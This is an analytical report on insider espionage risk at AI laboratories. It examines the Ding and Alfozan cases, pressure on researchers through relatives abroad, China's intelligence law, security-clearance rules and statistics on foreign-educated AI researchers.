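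In June 2022, at about the time the copying began, the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, emailed Ding to offer him the job of chief technology officer. According to the indictment, the salary was 100,000 yuan a month (then about $14,800, or some $178,000 a year), plus a bonus and shares. That salary is not unusual for a Google engineer, so the title and the shares may have mattered more. Prosecutors said that Ding owned 20% of the company, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). He was in China from late October 2022 until late March 2023 and took part in meetings to raise money for Rongshu.

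By early 2023 Ding was also setting up his own company, Zhisuan, with himself as chief executive. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either business. In November 2023 he presented Zhisuan in Beijing at an event held by MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm that trains new founders. The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026) describes the pitch as his attempt to become a successful entrepreneur. In a document from that month, Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's platform of ten thousand processors and said it only had to "replicate and upgrade" the platform.

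Google noticed in December 2023 that Ding was uploading files. He told an internal investigator that he wanted a record of his work and had no intention of leaving, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. In the same week, a colleague allegedly scanned Ding's access badge three times at a Google building, making it look as if Ding was at work. Mint identifies the colleague as an intern and says Ding was in China at the time. Neither report says whether the intern knew the reason for the favour.

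Ding then booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned by email. He had downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks earlier. Google learned of his presentation to investors soon after he resigned. The FBI searched his house and cloud account, and arrested him in March 2024.

### The charge of benefiting China

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft. In February 2025, they replaced these with seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret, according to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National In Relation To Alleged Plan To Steal*. A San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial.

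To convict on the espionage counts, the jury had to find that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government or a body it controls. Before the trial, his lawyers argued that the law also required proof that a government had sponsored the theft and that Ding had disclosed the secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected both arguments, but he thought it "dubious" that Ding had meant to benefit China rather than to benefit himself through an opportunity that China provided.

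The prosecution's evidence on this point came mainly from Ding's business plans. In late 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored talent plan in Shanghai and wrote that he would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. Prosecutors also showed that he hoped to help two state-controlled bodies, one with a supercomputer and the other with custom chips. After the verdict, an FBI official said that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government", though none of the counts required proof of that.

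Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions on 20 August 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. He did so mainly because the jury had convicted Ding of thefts between May 2022 and April 2023, while the evidence of plans to work with Chinese state bodies came from September 2023 onwards. Prosecutors replied that Ding could have had such a plan from the start, and pointed out that he had downloaded the files again in December 2023, when the plan certainly existed. Chhabria answered that they had not presented the December download to the jury as a theft of trade secrets.

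MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the order, in which Chhabria wrote that nothing at the trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government or that Ding meant to hand secrets to an official. According to the order, the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding intended "to make money off the Chinese government".

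The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* attributes the reversal to the prosecutors' failure to prove that Ding was working for China. But Ding could have been guilty even if he worked only for himself, as long as he knew at the time of the theft that a state body would benefit. Prosecutors failed to prove that he knew this at the time, and the ruling would probably have been less certain if he had approached the state bodies a year earlier.

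The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. Mint reports an additional fine of $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports $2,500. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Zhisuan was defunct, that Ding could face removal from the United States and that he would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company.

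Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort" at the sentencing. Twelve days earlier, he had called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his acquittal order, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The copying was persistent, but the business that was supposed to profit from it seems to have achieved little.

The Justice Department is appealing against the acquittal, and if it wins, the appeals court could restore the jury's verdict. Ding is appealing against his theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

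On 19 October 2026 the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money for a stake. MiraclePlus denied investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets, the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports. The sanctions concern commercial companies, and the announcement did not supply the evidence of government involvement that the trial had lacked.

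### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. On or about 30 September 2026, staff at one of its San Francisco buildings found an audio recorder, hidden in toilet paper, in a USB port on the back of a television in a conference room that executives used. OpenAI concluded that the recorder had been there for about two days and that its contents were encrypted, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

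The complaint says that Alfozan was not authorized to enter meetings in that room, but that security cameras showed him near it on several dates before the discovery. Footage from inside the room showed him apparently looking behind the television. Meetings there often covered unpublished research, product plans, business deals and dealings with governments. A recorder would therefore have captured executives discussing plans and perhaps some algorithmic secrets.

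The FBI arrested him on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with one offence, using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The complaint does not allege spying, but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, issued a statement about protecting American intellectual property from foreign threats.

Prosecutors alleged the links to Saudi Arabia in a later filing, which asked the court to keep Alfozan in custody. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports that he had exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026, most recently on 5 October. The royal told him about a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, repeatedly tried to recruit him for it and asked when he would leave OpenAI. Alfozan allegedly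 replied that he would stay until his stock vested, when the shares OpenAI had promised him would become his to keep. In May 2026, when the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, he answered "100", a common way to agree.

Court papers describe searches about executives' meetings with Saudi ministers. Such information would have interested a government dealing with OpenAI, and also an employee who hoped to be useful to one. Investigators found a note headed "Riyadh tasks", last edited on 13 September. Its tasks included finding an apartment, a job for his wife and a Saudi passport for his son.

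Alfozan had booked a one-way flight to Riyadh for 12 October, at the start of his parental leave. His wife and baby left the day after his arrest. Prosecutors say a Saudi military official paid for their tickets. The United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports that Judge Alex Tse ordered him held without bail on 19 October as a flight risk.

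Arguing for bail, his lawyers answered that he was trying to become an American citizen and had a citizenship interview on 6 November. They offered $1 million in assets as security. The reports of the hearing do not include a defence explanation for the recorder. The interview is some evidence that he had no settled plan to leave for good, though he could have wanted both American citizenship and a job in Riyadh.

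OpenAI dismissed Alfozan and said it had itself referred the matter to the FBI. It added that it had no indications of his "inappropriately accessing or exfiltrating model weights, source code, or customer data". The statement does not mention recorded conversations, the only thing the device could collect.

On 24 November the same judge, Tse, agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. Alfozan was to pay half, and three long-standing friends guaranteed the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Tse said the government's case was still limited to the interception charge and did not justify keeping him in jail. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, in remarks first reported by the New York Times. *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reports that Alfozan's lawyer looks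 forward to defending the case.

In October prosecutors had written that their investigation might lead to further serious charges, but they had brought none by the time of his release. The delay is weak evidence of what they will find, because in Ding's case the espionage counts came 11 months after the first indictment.

### The Saudi recruitment of Twitter staff

Prosecutors cited an older case when they argued that Alfozan might flee. In 2022 a jury found Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, guilty of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to identify the kingdom's critics on the platform. The evidence against him included a luxury watch and payments of about $300,000. Ali Alzabarah, a second employee whom prosecutors accused of helping the Saudis, left the United States before they could charge him.

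The Twitter case is firmer evidence of recruitment than anything yet public about OpenAI, because prosecutors showed what the Saudi officials wanted and what they gave in return. The officials' use of employees at an American technology company makes a similar explanation for the recorder somewhat more plausible, but it is not evidence about Alfozan. They wanted personal data about dissidents, whereas recordings from the OpenAI conference room would have contained business and research plans. Nationality was a poor guide to who had helped them, since Abouammo was a US citizen and Alzabarah a Saudi.

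### Motive, state direction and detection

Ding's motive seems to have been mainly personal ambition. He took a senior post at one start-up and founded another, and the Chinese state appears in the evidence as a possible customer and source of funds. Alfozan's motive is unknown. Prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted to improve his business prospects, to help a foreign government, or both. If their account of the messages is right, a future job in Saudi Arabia could explain either motive, because knowing what OpenAI's executives were planning would raise the standing of an engineer about to join a national AI project.

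Proving that a state asked for stolen information is harder than showing that it would have welcomed it. In the Xu and Abouammo cases, prosecutors could point to officials who had made requests and offered payment. No such request has emerged in Ding's case. In Alfozan's, the public evidence is a job offer from a royal and tickets that a military official allegedly paid for after the arrest. The payment suggests that someone in the Saudi state cared about the family, but it does not show that anyone there knew about the recorder, and reports do not establish whether the official used his own money.

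Neither AI case has so far produced proof that an insider was recruited. A competent service may leave few traces for a court to examine, and may prefer sources who believe they are dealing with a start-up or an investor, so the acquittal doesn't prove that Beijing had no interest in Ding's files. But by the same reasoning, any theft by an ambitious engineer could be called espionage, so this possibility can't replace evidence in a particular case.

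Both companies found the activity themselves, but Google took much longer. OpenAI estimates that it discovered the recorder about two days after it was installed. Google questioned Ding more than 18 months after his first upload, and no public evidence suggests that it had noticed the earlier copying. By then he had spent five months in China and taken part in fundraising for another company. His undisclosed second job was arguably a clearer warning than the files, but Google would have had to look outside its own network to find it.

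Ding and, if the charge is true, Alfozan also took risks that a trained source would try to avoid. Ding presented his company in public while he still worked at Google, and Alfozan allegedly hid a device behind the television, where anyone who looked could find it. People who make such mistakes are more likely to be prosecuted than a researcher who passes on what he remembers from a meeting.

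## Pressure on researchers through family abroad

Ding stood to gain a senior title and shares from the files he took, but a researcher who wants nothing from a foreign state may still help it if he fears for his parents. Family leverage is a state's ability to reward or punish a researcher through relatives within its reach. A coerced insider is someone who passes on information because he or his relatives have been threatened.

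Several governments have threatened or jailed relatives of dissidents and fugitives living abroad, and some of these cases are well documented. There is far less evidence that states obtain technology this way, and no public case shows a researcher at a frontier laboratory giving up secrets to protect a relative. Warnings that AI researchers could be pressured through their families therefore rely largely on cases involving other groups.

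### When relatives give a state leverage

An intelligence service that tries to pressure a researcher through a relative abroad, such as a mother in Shanghai or Tehran, will probably fail unless five conditions hold. The service must know what the researcher works on, be able to reach the relative, and make a threat or an offer that the researcher believes. The researcher must have something useful to supply and must think that reporting the approach is more dangerous than complying.

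An intelligence service can often learn from public sources what a researcher works on, but this is harder if the laboratory keeps project assignments private and the researcher has stopped publishing. A service that guesses wrong may threaten someone who has no useful information and who may go straight to the FBI.

A foreign government can reach relatives who live in its country, and sometimes those who only have property or a pension there or need its passport to travel. Emigration can put relatives out of reach, and estrangement can remove the pressure, which works only if the researcher cares what happens to them. A researcher's nationality alone doesn't determine how exposed they are. An American citizen whose grandmother lives in Chengdu may be more exposed than a Chinese citizen whose whole family has moved to California, and someone of Chinese descent may have no living relatives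 in China.

For a threat against his family to be credible, a researcher must believe both that the state will carry it out if he refuses and that it will leave them alone if he obeys. The second is hard to believe, because handing over a document is a crime that the state can then use against him as well. The state also loses much of its hold over him once it carries out the threat. Publicity can make carrying it out more damaging to the state, particularly if the researcher is well known, although some governments have jailed the relatives of famous critics anyway.

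Compartmentalisation, which limits each person's access to what their work requires, reduces what a coerced researcher can supply. A researcher who moves to another project or leaves the company will also have less to supply over time, but will still remember the methods they learned.

Whether a researcher reports an approach depends partly on his employer. If he refuses and tells nobody, the laboratory won't know that a foreign intelligence service is interested in its staff. He may think reporting is pointless, because the FBI can't protect a parent in another country, and risky, if his manager might take him off his project. A confidential reporting channel that protected people's jobs would weaken the service's position, but it wouldn't make the relatives any safer.

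An intelligence service can choose whom to approach, so these conditions tend to occur together in the people it approaches. The share of all researchers who have relatives abroad is therefore a poor measure of how many a service could coerce.

### Threats, favours and visits home

In an explicit threat, an officer states the harm and what the researcher must do to prevent it. Explicit threats are the easiest kind to prove, since the researcher can save a message or record a call, so a careful officer may avoid them. An implied threat can be as slight as a question about a father's heart condition from someone who would not ordinarily know about it. The researcher may understand what the caller means and still have no evidence to show an investigator. He may also be mistaken in hearing a threat, if the caller is a family friend.

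An official can also gain leverage over a researcher by doing favours for relatives, such as arranging a hospital bed, a school place or a promotion. The official may ask for nothing at first, then threaten to withdraw the favour once the family depends on it. Candace Claiborne, a US State Department employee who pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to defraud the United States, had concealed her contacts with Chinese intelligence agents. The agents gave her and someone close to her gifts worth tens of thousands of dollars, including tuition at a Chinese fashion school and a furnished apartment. Her case shows that an intelligence service may give benefits to people close to a source as well as to the source, though it involved no threat to a family abroad.

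When a researcher visits home, officials can pressure him directly. They can question him, search his phone or invite him to an informal talk over tea. They can also impose an exit ban, which stops him from leaving the country, sometimes without charging him with a crime. In June 2018 China barred two young Americans, Cynthia and Victor Liu, from leaving after they flew in to visit family. Their father, a former bank executive wanted in a fraud case, was living abroad. The siblings got home more than three years later.

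In July 2025 the State Department confirmed that China had stopped an employee of the US Patent and Trademark Office from leaving the country after a personal trip. According to news reports, he had not mentioned his government job on his visa application. No public evidence shows that anyone tried to recruit him, and Chinese officials can impose an exit ban over a lawsuit, a debt or a criminal inquiry. Still, the possibility of a ban may make a researcher with elderly parents in China more reluctant to offend the authorities.

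### Relatives of dissidents and fugitives

China's Ministry of Public Security launched Operation Fox Hunt in 2014 to pursue people who had gone abroad and whom China accuses of corruption and other crimes. Chinese authorities say Fox Hunt and a wider campaign, Sky Net, had brought back about 10,000 people by 2021. This total does not show how many returned because of pressure on relatives.

American prosecutors proved such pressure in detail in one case, which concerned the pursuit of Xu Jin, a former official from Wuhan living in New Jersey. In 2017 his pursuers brought his elderly father over from China to tell him that the family would suffer if he did not go back. The next year, two men left a note at his house promising that his wife and children would be all right if he returned and served ten years in prison. In June 2023 a Brooklyn jury convicted three men, including a former New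 York police sergeant, of stalking-related offences, and convicted two of them of acting as illegal agents of China. Although the threat was real and his father was within reach of the people making it, Xu had stayed in the United States and cooperated with the authorities.

Amnesty International interviewed 32 students from mainland China and Hong Kong at universities in Europe and North America for a 2024 report. Almost a third said that Chinese officials had harassed their families to stop the students from criticising the government abroad. Amnesty was looking for students with experience of repression, so this proportion can't be generalised to all Chinese students. The accounts include threats to passports, jobs and pensions, which would leave fewer traces than an arrest.

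Other states do the same. In 2019 Iran arrested the brother of Masih Alinejad, a journalist in New York, and later sentenced him to eight years in prison. A US indictment alleges that Iranian officials had earlier offered her relatives money to invite her to a third country, where agents could seize her, and that the relatives refused. In 2017 Saudi Arabia barred two children of Saad Aljabri, a former intelligence official, from leaving the country, and in 2020 it jailed them. The family describes this as an attempt to force him back from exile. In 2021 Russia arrested the father of Ivan Zhdanov, an associate of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, while Zhdanov was abroad. The official charge was abuse of a local government post.

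Freedom House, an American organisation that tracks political rights, recorded 1,219 physical incidents of repression across borders from 2014 to 2024, carried out in 103 countries by 48 governments. China was responsible for about 22% of them. The dataset counts acts such as killings, assaults, detentions and unlawful deportations. It excludes threats to relatives at home, which Freedom House calls coercion by proxy, so it cannot show how often governments put pressure on emigrants through their families, although people sometimes quote it for that purpose.

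These cases show that several states are able and willing to punish relatives. They are weaker evidence about espionage, where the state wants information rather than someone's silence or return. A state can see whether a dissident has stopped posting or a fugitive has boarded a plane, but it can't easily tell whether a frightened researcher has handed over his laboratory's best method or an older, inferior one. A government may also want other exiles to hear what happened to a critic's brother, whereas an intelligence service needs to keep its pressure on a source secret.

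### Pressure to obtain technology

Court cases that prove a state used relatives to obtain technology are very rare, and perhaps the clearest is more than 80 years old. William Sebold, a naturalised American who had worked in US aircraft plants, visited his mother in Germany in 1939. German intelligence officers questioned him about military aircraft and told him to return to the United States as a spy. According to the FBI, he agreed because he feared reprisals against his family. He then told staff at the American consulate in Cologne what had happened and offered to work for the FBI.

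Sebold met every condition for family leverage except that he thought reporting was the better choice. The FBI ran him as a double agent for nearly two years, and 33 members of a German spy ring were convicted as a result. By threatening Sebold into working as a courier, Germany gave the FBI a way into the whole network, so coercing people carries considerable risk for an intelligence service.

A more recent case involves a researcher, though no court has found that anyone coerced him. Iran arrested Ahmadreza Djalali, an Iranian-Swedish specialist in disaster medicine, when he visited in 2016 at the invitation of Iranian universities, and sentenced him to death the next year for spying for Israel. In a letter from prison, he wrote that Iranian intelligence had earlier asked him to collect information in Europe and that he had refused. Iran rejects his account, and his trial was far from a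 fair test of it. If his account is true, officials approached him because he had access to European institutions, then punished him when he came to Iran.

None of the modern technology convictions discussed so far rested on threats to relatives. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Lohn (2026) stated that the Communist Party had "tempted or coerced AI researchers to China". The statement does not separate job offers from threats. It also concerns researchers who move to China, in which case a laboratory loses an employee, rather than researchers who are forced to report secretly while still working there.

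Courts would probably see few cases even if coercion were fairly common. People who comply have good reason to stay silent, people who refuse seldom appear in an indictment, and prosecutors do not need to prove why a thief stole. But a defendant who had acted out of fear for his family would have a strong reason to say so before sentencing. Such claims are rare, which is some evidence against frequent coercion, though a defendant might keep quiet to protect his relatives. Studies of known spies also find coercion uncommon, but they leave out spies who were never caught.

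### Gladstone AI's claims

The most specific public claims about AI researchers come from Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from their consultancy, Gladstone AI. They interviewed more than 100 people, including intelligence professionals, special forces veterans and laboratory staff. All their sources for the claims about families are anonymous, and parts of the published text are blacked out. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes the report's tone as hawkish, although the report doesn't argue for or against a government project to build superintelligence.

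Harris and Harris write that China's Ministry of State Security routinely uses family, financial and other ties to pressure ethnic Chinese people to collect commercial intelligence. Citing intelligence professionals who had worked against these operations, they say the pressure begins with limits on a relative's healthcare or career and can escalate to the seizure of assets, the imprisonment or disappearance of relatives, and physical intimidation in the United States. They say this also happens to some American citizens of Chinese origin.

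Parts of this description match the public record. Prosecutors in the Brooklyn trial proved intimidation on American soil, and students told Amnesty about threats to their relatives' jobs. But both cases concerned people China wanted to bring back or keep quiet. Only the professionals' statements support the claim that the ministry uses the same methods to collect commercial secrets. The documents that Harris and Harris link beside that claim include the indictment of Ding, whose case involved no known threat to relatives.

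Harris and Harris's most striking story comes from a former national security executive. During a power cut that affected Berkeley, a resident assistant in a dormitory reportedly told US counterintelligence staff that the Chinese students were panicking. They had to check in at set times, and feared that if they missed a check-in, a mother might not get her insulin or a brother might lose permission to travel. The story passed from the students to the resident assistant, then to counterintelligence staff, then to the executive and finally to Harris and Harris, who give no date or number of students and cite no document. With a date, someone could at least look for the power cut and ask people who lived there about it.

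If the story is accurate, it is evidence of frightening surveillance of students, but it doesn't show that they stole anything. The executive nevertheless calls them China's "operatives", which assumes what needs to be proved.

A former senior intelligence official told Harris and Harris about non-public cases in which China had acquired unpublished Google research and made it available to university students. Google or the US government might be able to confirm this, but the account doesn't describe how the research got out. An intruder could have taken it from a document system without an insider's help. A former defence official thought that all the leading laboratories were "almost certainly severely penetrated" by the Chinese state. Harris and Harris recommend assuming that China already knows every American laboratory's algorithmic secrets, which may be prudent for someone designing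 a secure facility but isn't evidence that the secrets have been taken.

They also note that sources disagree about whom the ministry looks for. Public sources tend to stress Chinese nationality, but several former defence and intelligence officers told them that it gives priority to ethnicity. Even if the officers are right, that priority shows where the ministry searches for sources, not how likely any person is to agree. A ministry that approaches mainly ethnic Chinese people will mostly recruit ethnic Chinese people, even if few of them agree.

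The report is reasonable evidence that experienced officials believe the problem is serious. They may know of classified cases that would settle the question. But they spent their careers on suspected spies and saw little of the researchers who were never approached, so their impressions are a poor guide to how common the pressure is.

### What the National Intelligence Law requires

Many warnings about researchers with ties to China rely on a statute rather than on cases. Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies request that help. On a broad reading, a Chinese citizen in a San Francisco laboratory has a legal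 duty to hand over whatever an intelligence officer asks for.

Earlier security laws mainly required Chinese citizens to protect the state against foreign spies. In *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, Tanner (2017) argued that the new law shifted their duty from defence to offence by requiring them to help collect intelligence. The law permits punishment for obstructing intelligence work, but does not define obstruction or distinguish it from failing to help. It also gives no one an explicit right to refuse and, as Tanner pointed out, does not define "intelligence" in a way that would limit what officials may request.

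Jeremy Daum, an American lawyer who runs the website China Law Translate, took the opposite view in a 2024 essay, *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why It Doesn't Matter*. He doubted that Article 7 was meant to make citizens gather information. It has no enforcement mechanism of its own, and the law's penalties apply only to obstruction. Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the legitimate interests of individuals. Under Article 11, the agencies should collect information about foreign-linked acts that endanger China's security and interests, in order to prevent or punish those acts. A training method stolen from an American company doesn't fit that description well.

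Daum's reading fits the text better than the claim that the law orders citizens to spy. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article, goes well beyond the text when it says that the Party announced it would compel its citizens to steal secrets from the rest of the world. But Article 10 allows the agencies to work abroad by whatever means are necessary, and an official can stretch the word "interests". Daum's argument does not refute Tanner's point about the missing right to refuse, and Daum himself accepts that a direct request from the security services would be hard to resist.

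The penalties suggest that the statute is not the main source of leverage. Article 28 provides for dismissal, a warning or up to 15 days' detention for obstruction, with prosecution if the act amounts to a crime. China cannot detain a researcher while he is in San Francisco, and nothing in the law authorises punishing his mother in his place. Articles 19 and 31 prohibit officials from abusing their powers and make such abuse punishable. An officer who threatens to cut off her medicine is therefore probably breaking the law, even though people cite the same law to explain his power.

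The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* also describes the law as codifying existing practice, while adding some new principles. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, written for Sweden's National China Centre, argues that the law made little practical difference to Chinese citizens, because they had always found it hard to refuse the authorities. She reads the duty in Article 7 as extending to Chinese citizens abroad, and warns that foreign citizenship is no protection, since the state can use family or property in China to pressure people whom the article does not cover.

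China may not accept that someone has stopped being its citizen. Carlsson cites Gui Minhai, a Swedish publisher who China says has resumed his Chinese citizenship, and argues that Chinese leaders tend to define who is Chinese by ancestry. The leaders' claim on people of Chinese descent is a reason for a laboratory to protect those people, but it doesn't show whether they accept the claim.

An officer can cite the law to make a demand sound official, and a citizen who wants to refuse can't point to a clause that allows him to. The law has more force inside China. NCSC (2023), the US government's counterintelligence centre, warned that recent laws might compel Chinese employees of American companies there to help the intelligence services. For a researcher in California, the duty becomes pressing mainly when he visits home or when someone contacts his relatives. The same is true of researchers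 from Iran or Russia, whatever those countries' laws require.

### How security clearances treat relatives abroad

The US government has rules for judging foreign family ties when it decides who may see classified information. These do not apply to most laboratory employees, who need no security clearance for their ordinary work, but the rules are still a useful comparison because judges have applied them to individual families for decades.

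The director of national intelligence, acting as Security Executive Agent (2017), issued the current rules for all federal agencies. Under Guideline B, on foreign influence, contact with a relative who is a citizen or resident of another country can count against an applicant if it creates a "heightened risk" of exploitation, pressure or coercion. Officials must consider the country involved, including whether it is known to target Americans for secrets. Other grounds for concern include large foreign investments, undisclosed contacts and a conflict between protecting secrets and wanting to help someone abroad.

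Under the older wording, still available in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a security risk might exist simply because an applicant's immediate relatives were not US citizens or might be subject to duress. The newer rule requires some reason to think that a particular relationship in a particular country raises the risk.

An applicant can then offer facts that mitigate the concern. He might show that his relatives' jobs and location make it unlikely that he will have to choose between them and the United States. He might also show that his ties to the United States are so deep and long-standing that he would resolve any conflict in its favour, or that he rarely speaks to the people concerned. Promptly reporting approaches also helps. The earlier rule in FindLaw's *Guideline B—Foreign influence* refers to reporting "contacts, requests, or threats", and the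 current rules keep that provision. It is the only mitigating factor here that depends on what the applicant does after a foreign service contacts him.

In February 2026 an administrative judge at the Defense Department applied these tests to a 35-year-old American from Iraq. *ISCR Case No. 24-02253* (Foreman, 2026) recounts that the man had fled an armed militia, come to the United States as a refugee and become a citizen. He then moved back to Baghdad with his wife and children, and applied to work as a linguist for an American contractor. His parents, brother and sister lived in Iraq, and he spoke to them weekly. He did not let his children tell people that they were American, because he feared for their safety.

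Foreman denied the clearance because the applicant's concern for his family made him too vulnerable to pressure. An applicant with family in a hostile country has a "very heavy burden" of showing that neither he nor his family is open to that country's influence. The judge extended this burden to Iraq because powerful groups there target Americans. He also presumed that contact with close relatives is not casual.

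The judge ruled in the man's favour on a separate allegation that he preferred Iraq to the United States. The judge also noted that, under the executive order governing these cases, a denial is in no sense a finding about an applicant's loyalty. An official can therefore believe that an applicant is loyal and still decide that others could use his family against him.

Other applicants with relatives abroad have received clearances. In *ISCR Case No. 02-08127*, Leonard (2003) granted one under the older rules to someone with family ties to Vietnam. The Department of Defense (2019) granted another despite allegations of foreign influence, foreign preference and troubling outside activities. These decisions show that relatives abroad raise questions, but that applicants can answer them satisfactorily. They can't show how often such relatives lead to espionage, because the rules resolve any doubt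 against the applicant and a judge doesn't need to estimate the probability.

### Loyalty and coercion

Family ties abroad are a poor sign of disloyalty. Many people have relatives in China, Iran or Russia, in some cases because they left to escape the government, and very few of them steal anything. Threats against relatives may give a researcher a reason to dislike the state making them. Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, two of the most damaging spies in American history, sold secrets to Moscow for money and had no family there to protect.

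Researchers who are loyal can still be coerced. Someone who despises a foreign government may comply with its demands if it threatens a parent. Loyalty and vulnerability therefore need separate evidence, and a person's birthplace, surname or university is little evidence of either. Even an accurate list of relatives abroad would not show whether an intelligence service knew about the researcher's work, whether the researcher had access to anything valuable, or how the researcher would respond if the service made contact.

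A laboratory's suspicion of its researchers can also help a foreign intelligence service. If researchers with relatives in China expect the laboratory to hold any approach against them, fewer will report one, and the intelligence officer can truthfully tell them that the laboratory does not trust them. Sebold probably would not have become a double agent for the FBI if the American consulate had treated him as a German spy when he reported his recruitment.

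A coerced researcher is a victim of the state that threatens his family, but he may also be guilty of a serious crime against his employer. American criminal law recognises this to a limited extent through the defence of duress. In 1984 the federal appeals court for California considered the case of Juan Carlos Contento-Pachon, a Colombian taxi driver who had smuggled cocaine after a trafficker threatened to have his wife and child killed. The court ruled that a jury should hear his defence, even though his family was in Colombia and he had not gone to the police there, whom he believed to be corrupt.

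The duress defence requires an immediate threat of death or serious injury and no reasonable chance to escape it. A researcher who fears that his father will lose a pension, or that his sister will be refused a passport, would almost certainly fail that test. Prosecutors would also ask why he had not called the FBI while he was safe in California. Once he has handed over a first document, he may reasonably conclude that confessing would expose him to prison without making his family any safer.

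## How many top AI researchers are foreign nationals

A study of people who had papers at one academic conference in 2022 found that 38% of the top AI researchers in the United States had a first degree from a Chinese university. News reports about spying on AI laboratories often describe this figure as the share who are Chinese. The study and later counts of conference authors show how heavily American AI research depends on people who studied in other countries. They did not record nationality or relatives abroad, so they do not show how many of these researchers are foreign nationals or how many a foreign state could reach through their families.

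### How MacroPolo reached 38%

The figure comes from MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). MacroPolo, which has since closed, was a think tank of the Paulson Institute, which promotes ties between the United States and China. MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the most selective conferences in machine learning. Reviewers accepted about 2,700 of some 10,400 submissions for the December 2022 conference.

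This study counts anyone named as an author on an accepted paper as a "top" researcher. MacroPolo treats these people as roughly the top 20% of the field because the conference rejects most submissions. A doctoral student who is fifth author on a paper counts the same as the professor who led the work, while an engineer at OpenAI who publishes nothing is left out. MacroPolo also looked at a smaller group of 955 people whose papers were chosen for oral presentation. It calls them the "most elite" and places them in about the top 2%.

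According to MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, the team drew 186 papers at random and used LinkedIn, personal websites and other public pages to record the first degree, graduate school and current employer of all 867 authors. The team used the country of an author's first degree as the country of origin and counted Hong Kong as part of China.

Among the authors at US institutions, 38% had China as their country of origin and 37% had the United States. In the first edition, which sampled 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019, the shares were 27% and 31%.

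MacroPolo gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points for the whole sample and says it is wider for subgroups, which would include researchers at US institutions. About 42% of the authors in 2022, or some 364 people, were at US institutions, so the two shares correspond to roughly 138 graduates of Chinese universities and 135 graduates of American ones. A gap of three people is too small to establish that the first group had overtaken the second. The rise from 27% to 38% in the share from Chinese universities is large enough that at least part of it is probably real.

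The country of a researcher's first degree is a sensible measure for this kind of research, because people list their universities on their CVs but not their nationality, and most students take a first degree in the country where they grew up. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, call it "a rough proxy" for country of origin, and Sheehan helped write the first edition of the tracker. MacroPolo was less careful in its own summary, which referred to "foreign nationals" working in a different country. Its data could show only that they worked outside the country of their first degree.

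### The 38% figure in the press

In October 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, said on a podcast that he was 90% sure China had spies in both companies. He offered no evidence, and Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible. The figure returned to the news when Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster, reported that Coxon's statement had caused concern in American AI laboratories because almost 40% of their employees were Chinese.

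That claim misstates where these people work and calls them Chinese without adequate support. The 38% covers people at universities as well as companies, and only those with a paper at the conference. Most of a laboratory's employees, such as its product engineers, lawyers and sales staff, would never appear in the sample. "Chinese" is a guess based on their degrees. Later, the same article describes the figure more accurately, as a share of top AI specialists working in the United States.

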